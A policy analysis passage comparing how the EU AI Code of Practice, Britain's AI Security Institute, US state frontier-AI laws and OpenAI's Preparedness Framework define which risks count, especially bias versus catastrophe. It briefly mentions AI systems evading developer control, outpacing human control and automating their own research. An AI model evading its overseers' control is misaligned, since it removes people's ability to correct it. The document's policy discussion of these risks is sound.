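Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the final text is stronger on this than the third draft. Appendix 1 names five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they list possible risks. The examples include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power. The expert survey's severity scale did not properly cover mental health or animal welfare.

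A company can still drop any of these examples at the next step, when it examines each risk on its list and keeps those with the "essential characteristics". These repeat the conditions of the legal definition. The risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The four specified risks are exempt from this examination.

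Suppose a developer learns that recruiters use its newest model to rank job applications and that the model ranks people with foreign-sounding names lower. Non-discrimination is on the list of examples, so the developer has to consider this bias. But if older and weaker models show the same bias, the developer can conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and assess it no further. The number of applicants who lose out does not affect this conclusion, although an estimate of expected harm would depend heavily on it.

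If the developer decides instead that the bias is a systemic risk, it has strict duties to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, define how much risk it would accept, and hold back or restrict the model until the risk is acceptable. These duties are nearly the same as those for biological weapons. The main difference is that for risks outside the compulsory four, the developer may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. The developer's own decision about whether a risk is systemic therefore largely determines what it must do.

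The AI Office can check that decision to some extent. Each signatory must send it a report describing how the company searched for risks of all five types. Signatories must also consider risk information that the AI Office or its scientific panel sends them. Firms that build products on the models have less information. The appliedAI Institute, a German research body, complained that under the third draft, risk documents would go only to the AI Office, so these firms could not see how the model's developer had made its decisions.

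The Code has no common severity scale. A company may rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. In the second draft, the drafters hoped for tiers on a scale that would be comparable across companies where possible, but the final rules on tiers only require them to be appropriate and measurable. Companies must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also include its tendencies. This suits weapons and hacking, where an evaluator can test whether a model can do something dangerous. Appendix 1 classifies bias as a tendency, so companies may leave it out of their tier definitions.

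The Code suggests that companies consult people affected by a model but does not require it. It lists eight ways to gather information, the last of which is to interview lay people and consult communities, including vulnerable groups. It also includes "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" among eleven suggestions for monitoring a model after its release.

Under the Code, a danger from next year's models can count before it has harmed anyone. Signatories must estimate when they will build a model that reaches the next tier of danger, and their regular reviews must consider the following 12 months. They must also take current trends in AI development into account. The Code invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of data does not justify ignoring a risk.

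### The dispute over the words "specific to"

The drafters defended their reading of the law in a statement that accompanied the final text. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces the statement on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The drafters wrote that the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. They asked the Commission to enforce the duties only for such risks, partly because they expected hundreds of models to pass the computing threshold within a few years, and rules written for a handful of companies would then apply to many more.

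The wording of the definition supports them. It lists reach as one reason a risk can have a significant impact. The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities comes first and applies whatever causes the impact.

Several of the Act's negotiators disagreed. In a letter published on 25 March 2025, members of the European Parliament from different parties and the representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They said lawmakers had never meant to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused which models fall under the rules with which risks their makers must assess. Once a model falls under the rules, they argued, its maker should assess all of its large-scale harms.

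They could point to Recital 110, part of the Act's introduction, which names harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy when it explains systemic risk. But recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. Negotiators' later statements about their intentions carry even less weight, because parliaments and governments adopt only the text.

The critics' better argument is that the Commission can designate a model because of its reach, so it would be strange for the law to exempt the harms that depend on that reach. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues use the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 fell below the computing threshold, but the Commission could still designate it for other reasons, such as its number of users. If DeepSeek then signed the Code in its March 2025 form, it would have to assess whether R1 helps people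 make biological weapons, but it could ignore the bias that R1 might spread to its users.

Much also depends on how strictly one reads "specific to". The drafters evidently read it loosely, since they describe the risk of cyber offence as including a significant lowering of the barriers for attackers, which means that advanced models make an old problem worse. By that standard, some kinds of discrimination should qualify as well. If the phrase covered only harms that cannot happen without the most advanced models, it would exclude cyberattacks and propaganda too, because both existed long before these models.

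CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better and were also more prejudiced against people who speak it. If this kind of bias grows with a model's abilities, it is a risk of advanced capabilities even under the drafters' interpretation. One line of research on one dialect does not establish this for discrimination in general, but it suggests that a company should test for the effect before deciding that bias in its newest model is nothing new.

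### Whether other laws protect rights instead

The third draft's writers called rights risks serious but argued that other rules dealt with them better, especially the parts of the AI Act that apply to finished AI systems. This argument has some merit. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on the job, the applicants and the recruiter's instructions, which the model's developer doesn't know. The company that sells the tool, or the employer that uses it, can test it on real job applications.

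CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each. The AI Act's strict duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, so a product can contain a very powerful model and not be subject to them. Even for high-risk systems, the duty to manage risks covers only risks that the system's maker can reasonably reduce through its own design or through technical information. A small firm that builds a hiring tool cannot retrain the model underneath it. The firm may not know what to look for either, because the third draft required model developers to document their checks for bias but not to share them with such firms.

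The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data in AI models, but regulators decide case by case how far it applies. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to rights.

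CDT responded that model developers should be responsible too. If a developer doesn't find a bias in its model, each of the perhaps thousand firms that use the model has to find it separately, and some would fail. The finished product would still need testing, since a model that seems fair in general can treat people unfairly in a particular job market. The civil society letter points out that, under the Act, developers are expected to deal with systemic risks whether or not other companies also have duties. The drafters' argument that downstream firms are better placed to test for bias is a good reason to give those firms duties, but a weaker reason to relieve developers of theirs.

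The argument also relied on the downstream duties taking effect. Under the AI Act's original timetable, makers and users of most high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, would have had to meet these strict duties from 2 August 2026. That is also the start date for the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

The enforcement power began on schedule, but the high-risk duties were postponed by an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses such as hiring and benefits now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months for people applying for a job or a benefit. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028.

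At least until the end of 2027, the delay weakens the drafters' claim that other parts of the Act would protect people from discrimination. It does not make their reading of the definition wrong. The drafters did not cause the delay and could not have counted on it when they finished in July 2025. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to it later, and the Parliament's negotiators had been among the Code's critics.

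In the meantime, anti-discrimination laws and the GDPR still apply, and a rejected applicant can go to court. But the applicant first has to suspect that software treated them unfairly, which is hard to tell from a single rejection. The high-risk duties were meant to find such faults before anyone lost a job because of them. Victims of fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material are in a better position, because the same amending law bans such AI-generated material from 2 December 2026. The drafters' reliance on other laws therefore looks more reasonable for these harms.

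Until December 2027, a signatory has to check whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, but nobody has a general duty under the AI Act to check in advance whether the same model ranks job applicants by ethnicity, unless its developer decides that this bias is a systemic risk. The AI Office could narrow the gap without a new law by sending companies evidence of such bias, which signatories would have to consider when they compile their lists of risks. The chairs also recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. The first review would then fall in mid-2027, a few months before the postponed duties for hiring and benefits begin.

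## The change of remit at Britain's AI institute

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The European drafters made a similar cut a month later, when they moved discrimination to an optional list. The institute's scientists test the most advanced models, often before release, and advise ministers on the results. They cannot order a company to change anything, but their list of risks largely determines which dangers the government examines before a model reaches the public.

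### The founding remit

Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in November 2023 out of an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) says the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised research on all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute also took over the taskforce's advisory board, which the government described as "industry heavyweights from national security to computer science". That description doesn't suggest much input from people who had lost a job or a benefit to faulty software.

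Matt Clifford, who helped organise the government's AI Safety Summit that month, defined safety just as broadly. He told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that bias and discrimination were "dimensions of safety", along with misinformation and electoral interference. He added that AI had not created many of these risks but was making them worse.

### Kyle's reasons for the change

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, while his own department would deal with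 bias. He noted that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months.

Kyle's examples involve people who set out to do harm. Fraud and child abuse are present harms, so he was not simply putting future disasters ahead of people whom AI already hurts. But biased hiring software usually has no attacker behind it. If a fraudster uses AI to take £5,000 from one person, and a biased model costs another person £5,000 in wages, only the first loss falls within the institute's focus. The exception is loss of control, which Kyle kept because risks might also come "from the models themselves".

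Kyle also claimed that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no survey. In his letter, he does not mention consulting anyone, including regulators, researchers or people affected by biased systems. The institute was part of his department, so he could change its focus without a vote in Parliament. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, told the technology news site UKTN that it would contact the department and the institute after the announcement. On Arnstein's ladder, telling people about a decision afterwards is only informing.

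Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the change as a political move to align Britain with the Trump administration. Both countries had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit that same week. The timing is consistent with a political motive but is weak evidence for one, and Kyle's stated reasons were about security.

Ministers and officials also disputed that much had changed. Kyle's department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security", in a statement published by DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site. But Meyer pointed out that the institute had worked on social harms and invited grant applications on them, including the danger that AI might reinforce biases in transport or emergency services.

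Both accounts could be partly true, because an institute can list a risk in its remit and assign very few staff to it. But the change matters even if bias was a low priority, because researchers who notice a problem can follow it up more easily when it falls within their remit than when a minister has publicly excluded it.

### Specialisation and its critics

The best argument for a narrower remit is that few other bodies can do the security work. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires specialists and access to sensitive information. The institute works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and a university or charity could not easily do the same. Outside researchers can study many kinds of bias without such access. Bias also depends heavily on how an organisation uses a model, as the European drafters argued,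 so an institute that tests models in a laboratory will miss some of it.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to address the harms that Britain's AI institute had dropped. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. His objection is compatible with the AI institute specialising, which works well only if another body covers the remaining risks. Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias and had received no answer when his article came out.

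Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at Full Fact, objected to treating transparency and security as competing goals. He argued that if the government ignores the data companies use to train models, it leaves important decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. Training data is also partly a security question, since it affects what information about weapons a model can provide as well as which prejudices it reproduces.

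The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was concerned about the rigour and independence of safety testing rather than bias. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, expected the British institute to turn towards military uses of AI and welcomed signs that it might investigate their dangers. But she feared superficial checks that would give unsafe systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The UK government announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which also included an agreement with the AI company Anthropic to help grow the economy. A government that wants a company's help with growth has a reason to dislike bad test results for that company's models. This conflict of interest is worth guarding against, although it doesn't show that anyone softened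 a result.

### Who deals with bias instead

In his letter, Kyle named two of his department's programmes as work on bias but gave no budget for either. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and the work on "AI assurance" promotes safe and responsible use. Such programmes can help willing companies find bias but cannot force any company to fix it.

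That job falls to regulators. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 of them have responsibilities that include AI, but none regulates only AI. Three of them described their work to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. The table draws on the committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

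| Regulator | Responsibility | Powers and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination by employers, service providers and public bodies | Can enforce the Equality Act; annual budget of £17.1 million, frozen since 2012 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Personal data across the whole economy | Will gain powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses |
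| Ofcom | Communications, including online safety and some protection of free expression | About 100 technology experts and 60 specialists in AI and machine learning |

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, described its frozen budget as a 35% cut over ten years. She expected a small increase in the next financial year, but the commission had also taken on new duties, such as overseeing reports on the gender pay gap. The commission has the clearest legal duty to act on discrimination, and lack of money was one of the biggest obstacles she named.

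Her example was HMRC, the tax authority, which had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. She told the committee that in 63% of the cases they had not left permanently. Some had never taken their flight, and others might have come home across the Irish land border, a route the data missed. The example supports her request for more oversight of social security, but it does not show that the institute should have kept its old remit, because a body that tests the world's most advanced models would probably never have looked at HMRC's travel data.

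The institute's absence matters more before a model's release, because none of the three regulators can refuse to approve a new AI product and they mostly act once a product is in use. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended this arrangement to the same committee later that month, arguing that existing law already covers discrimination and that the institute adds testing before release (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). But that testing does not focus on discrimination, so an employer could be liable for a bias that only the model's developer could have found early.

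In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that had promised to deal with bias. He moved AI regulation to a business department, misinformation to the culture department and the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. Three months later his government promised the institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

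The institute's extra £120 million is about seven times the equality commission's annual budget. The comparison is rough, because the money may cover several years and the commission's work goes far beyond AI. Testing advanced models is also expensive, whereas a discrimination case may mainly need lawyers. Even so, if a regulator cannot afford to investigate AI, people have to bring their own cases.

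### What the institute studies now

The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also describes progress on safeguards, with the time testers needed to find a general way around the safety rules rising from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Testers still found weaknesses in every system.

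Some research on social effects continued. The AI Security Institute ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. Persuasion fits a security remit because a hostile state could use it to influence voters. The findings could also help protect people from companies that use the same techniques to sell things, even though no attacker is involved.

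The institute's work on loss of control grew, although Meyer had thought in February 2025 that the institute was giving it up. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that in July 2025 the institute launched a fund of over £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human direction. In November 2026 the institute's directors told Burnham they believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

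The emphasis changed quickly. In February, Narayan had welcomed an international shift from "very long-term questions" to harms that people already experience, such as violence against women and girls. By the end of November, Burnham was asking the G20 countries to agree on four principles. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them as human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and using AI for good while keeping it from bad actors. None of them mentions discrimination. The government's advisers now thought the danger might be close, so the government had not necessarily started to care more about distant generations.

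The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. These overlap with the British institute's work, but Lutnick also wanted the centre to promote American innovation. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It receives about 10 million dollars a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget,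 according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

### The call for a single regulator

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and one independent regulator with statutory powers. It found that current law mostly applies when someone uses a system, which leaves the system's designers with too little responsibility. Its proposals, set out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, would give duties to everyone from the developer to the final user. Systems with a high risk of violating human rights would need approval in advance. The regulator could punish companies that broke the rules, and would be the central place for people to raise concerns about AI.

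The committee addressed future harms as well as present ones. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of very powerful AI systems among the activities the committee wanted to prohibit, alongside uses such as subliminal techniques. The committee also wanted a public consultation on the details of the banned uses. This would give people more say than they had over the institute's remit, though the government and Parliament would still make the final decision.

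That same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model before its release. The incident showed how much the institute depends on companies' goodwill, which a regulator with legal power to demand access would not need.

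Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom wondered whether electricity might be a closer comparison, since governments usually regulate a general-purpose technology through the sectors that use it. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, also preferred to rely on existing regulators in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor of the law firm Brabners warn in *AI & Human Rights* (2026) that a central body could lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

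These objections apply more strongly to replacing the existing regulators than to adding a body that tests models before release and gives those regulators its findings. Either body would have to divide its budget between bias and biological weapons, and the institute's early years suggest that a broad remit does not guarantee much work on every risk it covers. A statutory duty to cover discrimination would at least be harder to drop, because a minister would need Parliament's agreement to repeal it.

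The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

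## What counts as a catastrophe in American state laws

Several American states had passed AI laws while a parliamentary committee in Britain was still asking for one. California, New York and Illinois require companies with the most capable models to plan for catastrophes. Colorado regulates software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and its law applies even to a single refusal. An earlier Colorado law would have required companies to prevent discrimination by such software, but the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect.

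### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's law, SB 53, dates from September 2025. It covers "frontier models", which it defines by the amount of computing used to train them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public archive, contains the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

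- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property"

The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
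- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The same definition appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later. New York originally used a different term. The amended version adopted California's term and specified that the harm must come from a single incident, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

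All three laws exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, so a lawful military use of a model falls outside the definition no matter how many people it kills. They also exclude falls in share prices, so a market panic over an AI accident would not count as a billion-dollar loss.

Computing power and revenue, not the figures for deaths and damage, determine which companies have duties. The laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, and most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings, an American research institute, estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies.

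These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The figures determine which risks the framework must address. A company may also write about bias, but none of the three laws requires it to.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, some of which can be much smaller than a catastrophe. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, the developer must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A single injury requires a report only if it comes from a kind of failure these laws cover.

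### What the figures imply about a death

Like the experts' severity scale, the statutes treat a number of deaths and a sum of money as equally bad. The scale implied $100,000 per death, while the statutes' thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion imply $20 million. The statutes count a serious injury the same as a death, so it has the same implied value.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, gives the bill's threshold at that time as more than 100 people or $1 billion, which implies $10 million per person. Legislators later lowered the number of people to 50 and left the dollar amount unchanged, which doubled the implied value of a life to $20 million.

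A high implied value of a life helps people who own little, because 51 deaths count the same in a poor town as in a rich one. The money threshold favours the rich town. Suppose a cyberattack by an AI system starts fires that destroy 2,000 homes but injure nobody. If the homes were worth $600,000 each, the damage would be $1.2 billion and the attack would count as a catastrophe. If just as many families lost homes worth $150,000 each, the damage would be $300 million and the attack wouldn't count.

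The two thresholds also don't combine. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage meets neither, even though its total cost would be $1.7 billion at $20 million per death.

### Why small losses never reach the threshold

Suppose many employers use hiring software built on a frontier model, and the model gives lower scores to applicants over 50. Over three years, 400,000 of them miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got, and each loses $5,000 in wages. Their losses total $2 billion, twice the threshold. But each rejection is a separate decision, so the largest single incident is a loss of $5,000.

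None of the three laws defines "incident", so a court could conceivably accept that the release of the faulty model was the single incident. The applicants' harm would still not meet the other part of the definition, because unfairly scoring a job application isn't a cyberattack, a weapon, an escape from control or one of the listed crimes. Lost wages may not count as lost "property" either. Removing the single-incident rule would therefore not be enough to bring discrimination under these laws.

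The rule matters more for fraud, which the law includes in its list of crimes as "theft by false pretense". The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If an AI system acting on its own had tricked 600,000 people out of $2,000 each, the $1.2 billion total could have counted as one scheme. Under the narrower final wording, the developer can argue that there were 600,000 separate incidents of $2,000.

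### How Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set no minimum number of victims. It applied to "high-risk" systems and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies would have had to manage the risks of these systems and carry out impact assessments, written studies of how a system could affect people.

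Legislators postponed the start of Colorado's law from February 2026 to 30 June. The law faced considerable criticism from industry and a Trump administration executive order against state AI laws, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged the law in federal court, which temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending.

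A bipartisan committee of state legislators had recommended the changes in the replacement bill, SB 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the committee was created because of growing concern about overregulation, and cites the federal campaign against state laws and the EU's decision to postpone its own high-risk rules. The bill was introduced on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

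It is hard to say how much federal opposition contributed to the Act's replacement. The lawsuit and the court order put pressure on the state in the final weeks, but lawmakers had been trying to revise the Act since it became law in 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, so it cannot have caused the first doubts. The replacement also had broad bipartisan support. The court order was temporary and did not settle whether the old law was valid.

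The new law also begins on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that x.AI's lawsuit, then pending, could delay it. The new law removes the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. Instead, the signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), gives people rights when software helps make a "consequential decision" about them, meaning a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services such as benefits.

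An applicant over 50 in the hiring example would have these rights:

1. The employer must disclose beforehand that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must explain the decision and the software's role in plain language.
3. The applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer needs the power to overturn it and must not simply accept the software's output.

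The right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right to corrections does not cover scores or predictions. If the software had the applicant's correct age but scored them unfairly because of it, they would have no wrong data to correct. The employer can also withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the applicant it is doing so.

Most of the law does not apply to health-care providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy rules, except when they make decisions about jobs. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to enforce the law in the 2026–27 budget year and assumed it would need 0.4 of an extra post. Although the law will be in force for only half of that year, this is still very little money and staff for checking employers, lenders and landlords across a state.

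### Who can bring a claim

| Law | Smallest harm covered | Who can sue under it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident | Attorney general; risk staff whose employer retaliates against them | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
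| Colorado, SB 26-189 | One person refused, or offered much worse terms | Attorney general | Set by the state's consumer protection law |

The table leaves out some smaller incidents that companies only have to report.

The first three laws penalize companies for failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow their own frameworks, whether or not anyone was hurt. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

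Survivors of a catastrophe cannot sue under any of the three laws, but they can still sue under others, such as those on negligence, because all three leave existing rights in place. A separate bill that a senator introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would exempt developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

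In all three states, members of the public can report an incident. Officials must review reports from companies, but they only "may" review those from the public. In California, company staff who work on these risks can go to court if their employer punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

In Colorado, only the attorney general, not a rejected job applicant, can sue a company over a missing notice or a refused review. If the problem is fixable, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before being sued. This grace period does not have to apply to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

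The applicant can still sue for discrimination under Colorado's older civil rights law. The new law helps a little by confirming that the software's developer can be liable as well as the employer, each according to its share of the fault. It also cancels contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately because of this provision.

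### Why the catastrophe laws spread

Two more large states adopted California's definition within a year, while Colorado dropped the main duty in its own law before anyone had to comply with it. But the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or misleading consumers, and that New York's law is unusual in focusing on catastrophes.

The catastrophe laws also became weaker before they passed. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, requires companies to explain how they manage such risks but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Colorado likewise replaced a duty to prevent harm with a duty to provide information.

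The number of affected companies probably explains much of the difference in how the laws fared. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, and according to its opening findings, the major ones already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required new work from many kinds of business, which gave each of them a reason to object.

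SB 53's opponents included two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. An earlier version passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation. The Daily Herald reported that he warned against letting a few companies push costs "onto ordinary people". The law he signed guards against this in sudden disasters, but it does not cover costs that reach people a few thousand dollars at a time.

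### Whether existing law is enough

Narrow laws have practical advantages. A developer can tell from its computing use and revenue whether the law imposes duties on it, and regulators have only a few companies to watch. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms, though they acknowledged that those firms' models might also become dangerous and require another law. Lawsuits alone are also poorly suited to catastrophes, because a court case can start only after the harm, and even a very rich company might be unable to pay for it.

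Supporters of narrow laws can also argue that a special AI law mainly adds paperwork, because discrimination is already illegal. An employer that rejects people because of their age breaks the same law whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and under Colorado's new Act, using software is no excuse.

As in Europe, a single rejection proves little. Suppose the software lets through 10% of younger applicants and 5% of equally qualified older ones. An older applicant who is rejected gets the same result as 90% of the younger ones. The difference appears only when someone compares many applicants' results, and the employer and its software supplier hold those records.

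Colorado's new law solves part of this problem. The applicant will learn that software influenced the decision, and can ask for the software's name, its developer and the types of data it used. That is more than most applicants know now, and it could help a lawyer find other people whom the same product rejected. But the employer does not have to check how the software scored everyone else, let alone reveal it. The impact assessments in the 2024 Act would probably have made more companies look for such patterns before anyone complained, although a company may not be thorough when it assesses its own software.

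So the argument from existing law justifies a separate law for catastrophes better than it justifies dropping the duty to prevent discrimination.

People affected by hiring software will have some say in how Colorado applies its new law. The attorney general must write detailed rules by 1 January 2027, after at least one public hearing and a process that includes consumer advocates. By the same date, and every year after that, California officials must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but they don't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. They must consider input from academics, industry, open-source programmers and government bodies, among others.

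## How AI companies choose risks and consult the public

The American catastrophe laws require large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks but let the companies decide most of its content. A company's safety framework sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and its list of capabilities largely determines which dangers can delay a product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was one of the earliest.

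### From capability to safeguard

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" when it creates a new kind of danger.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
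| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

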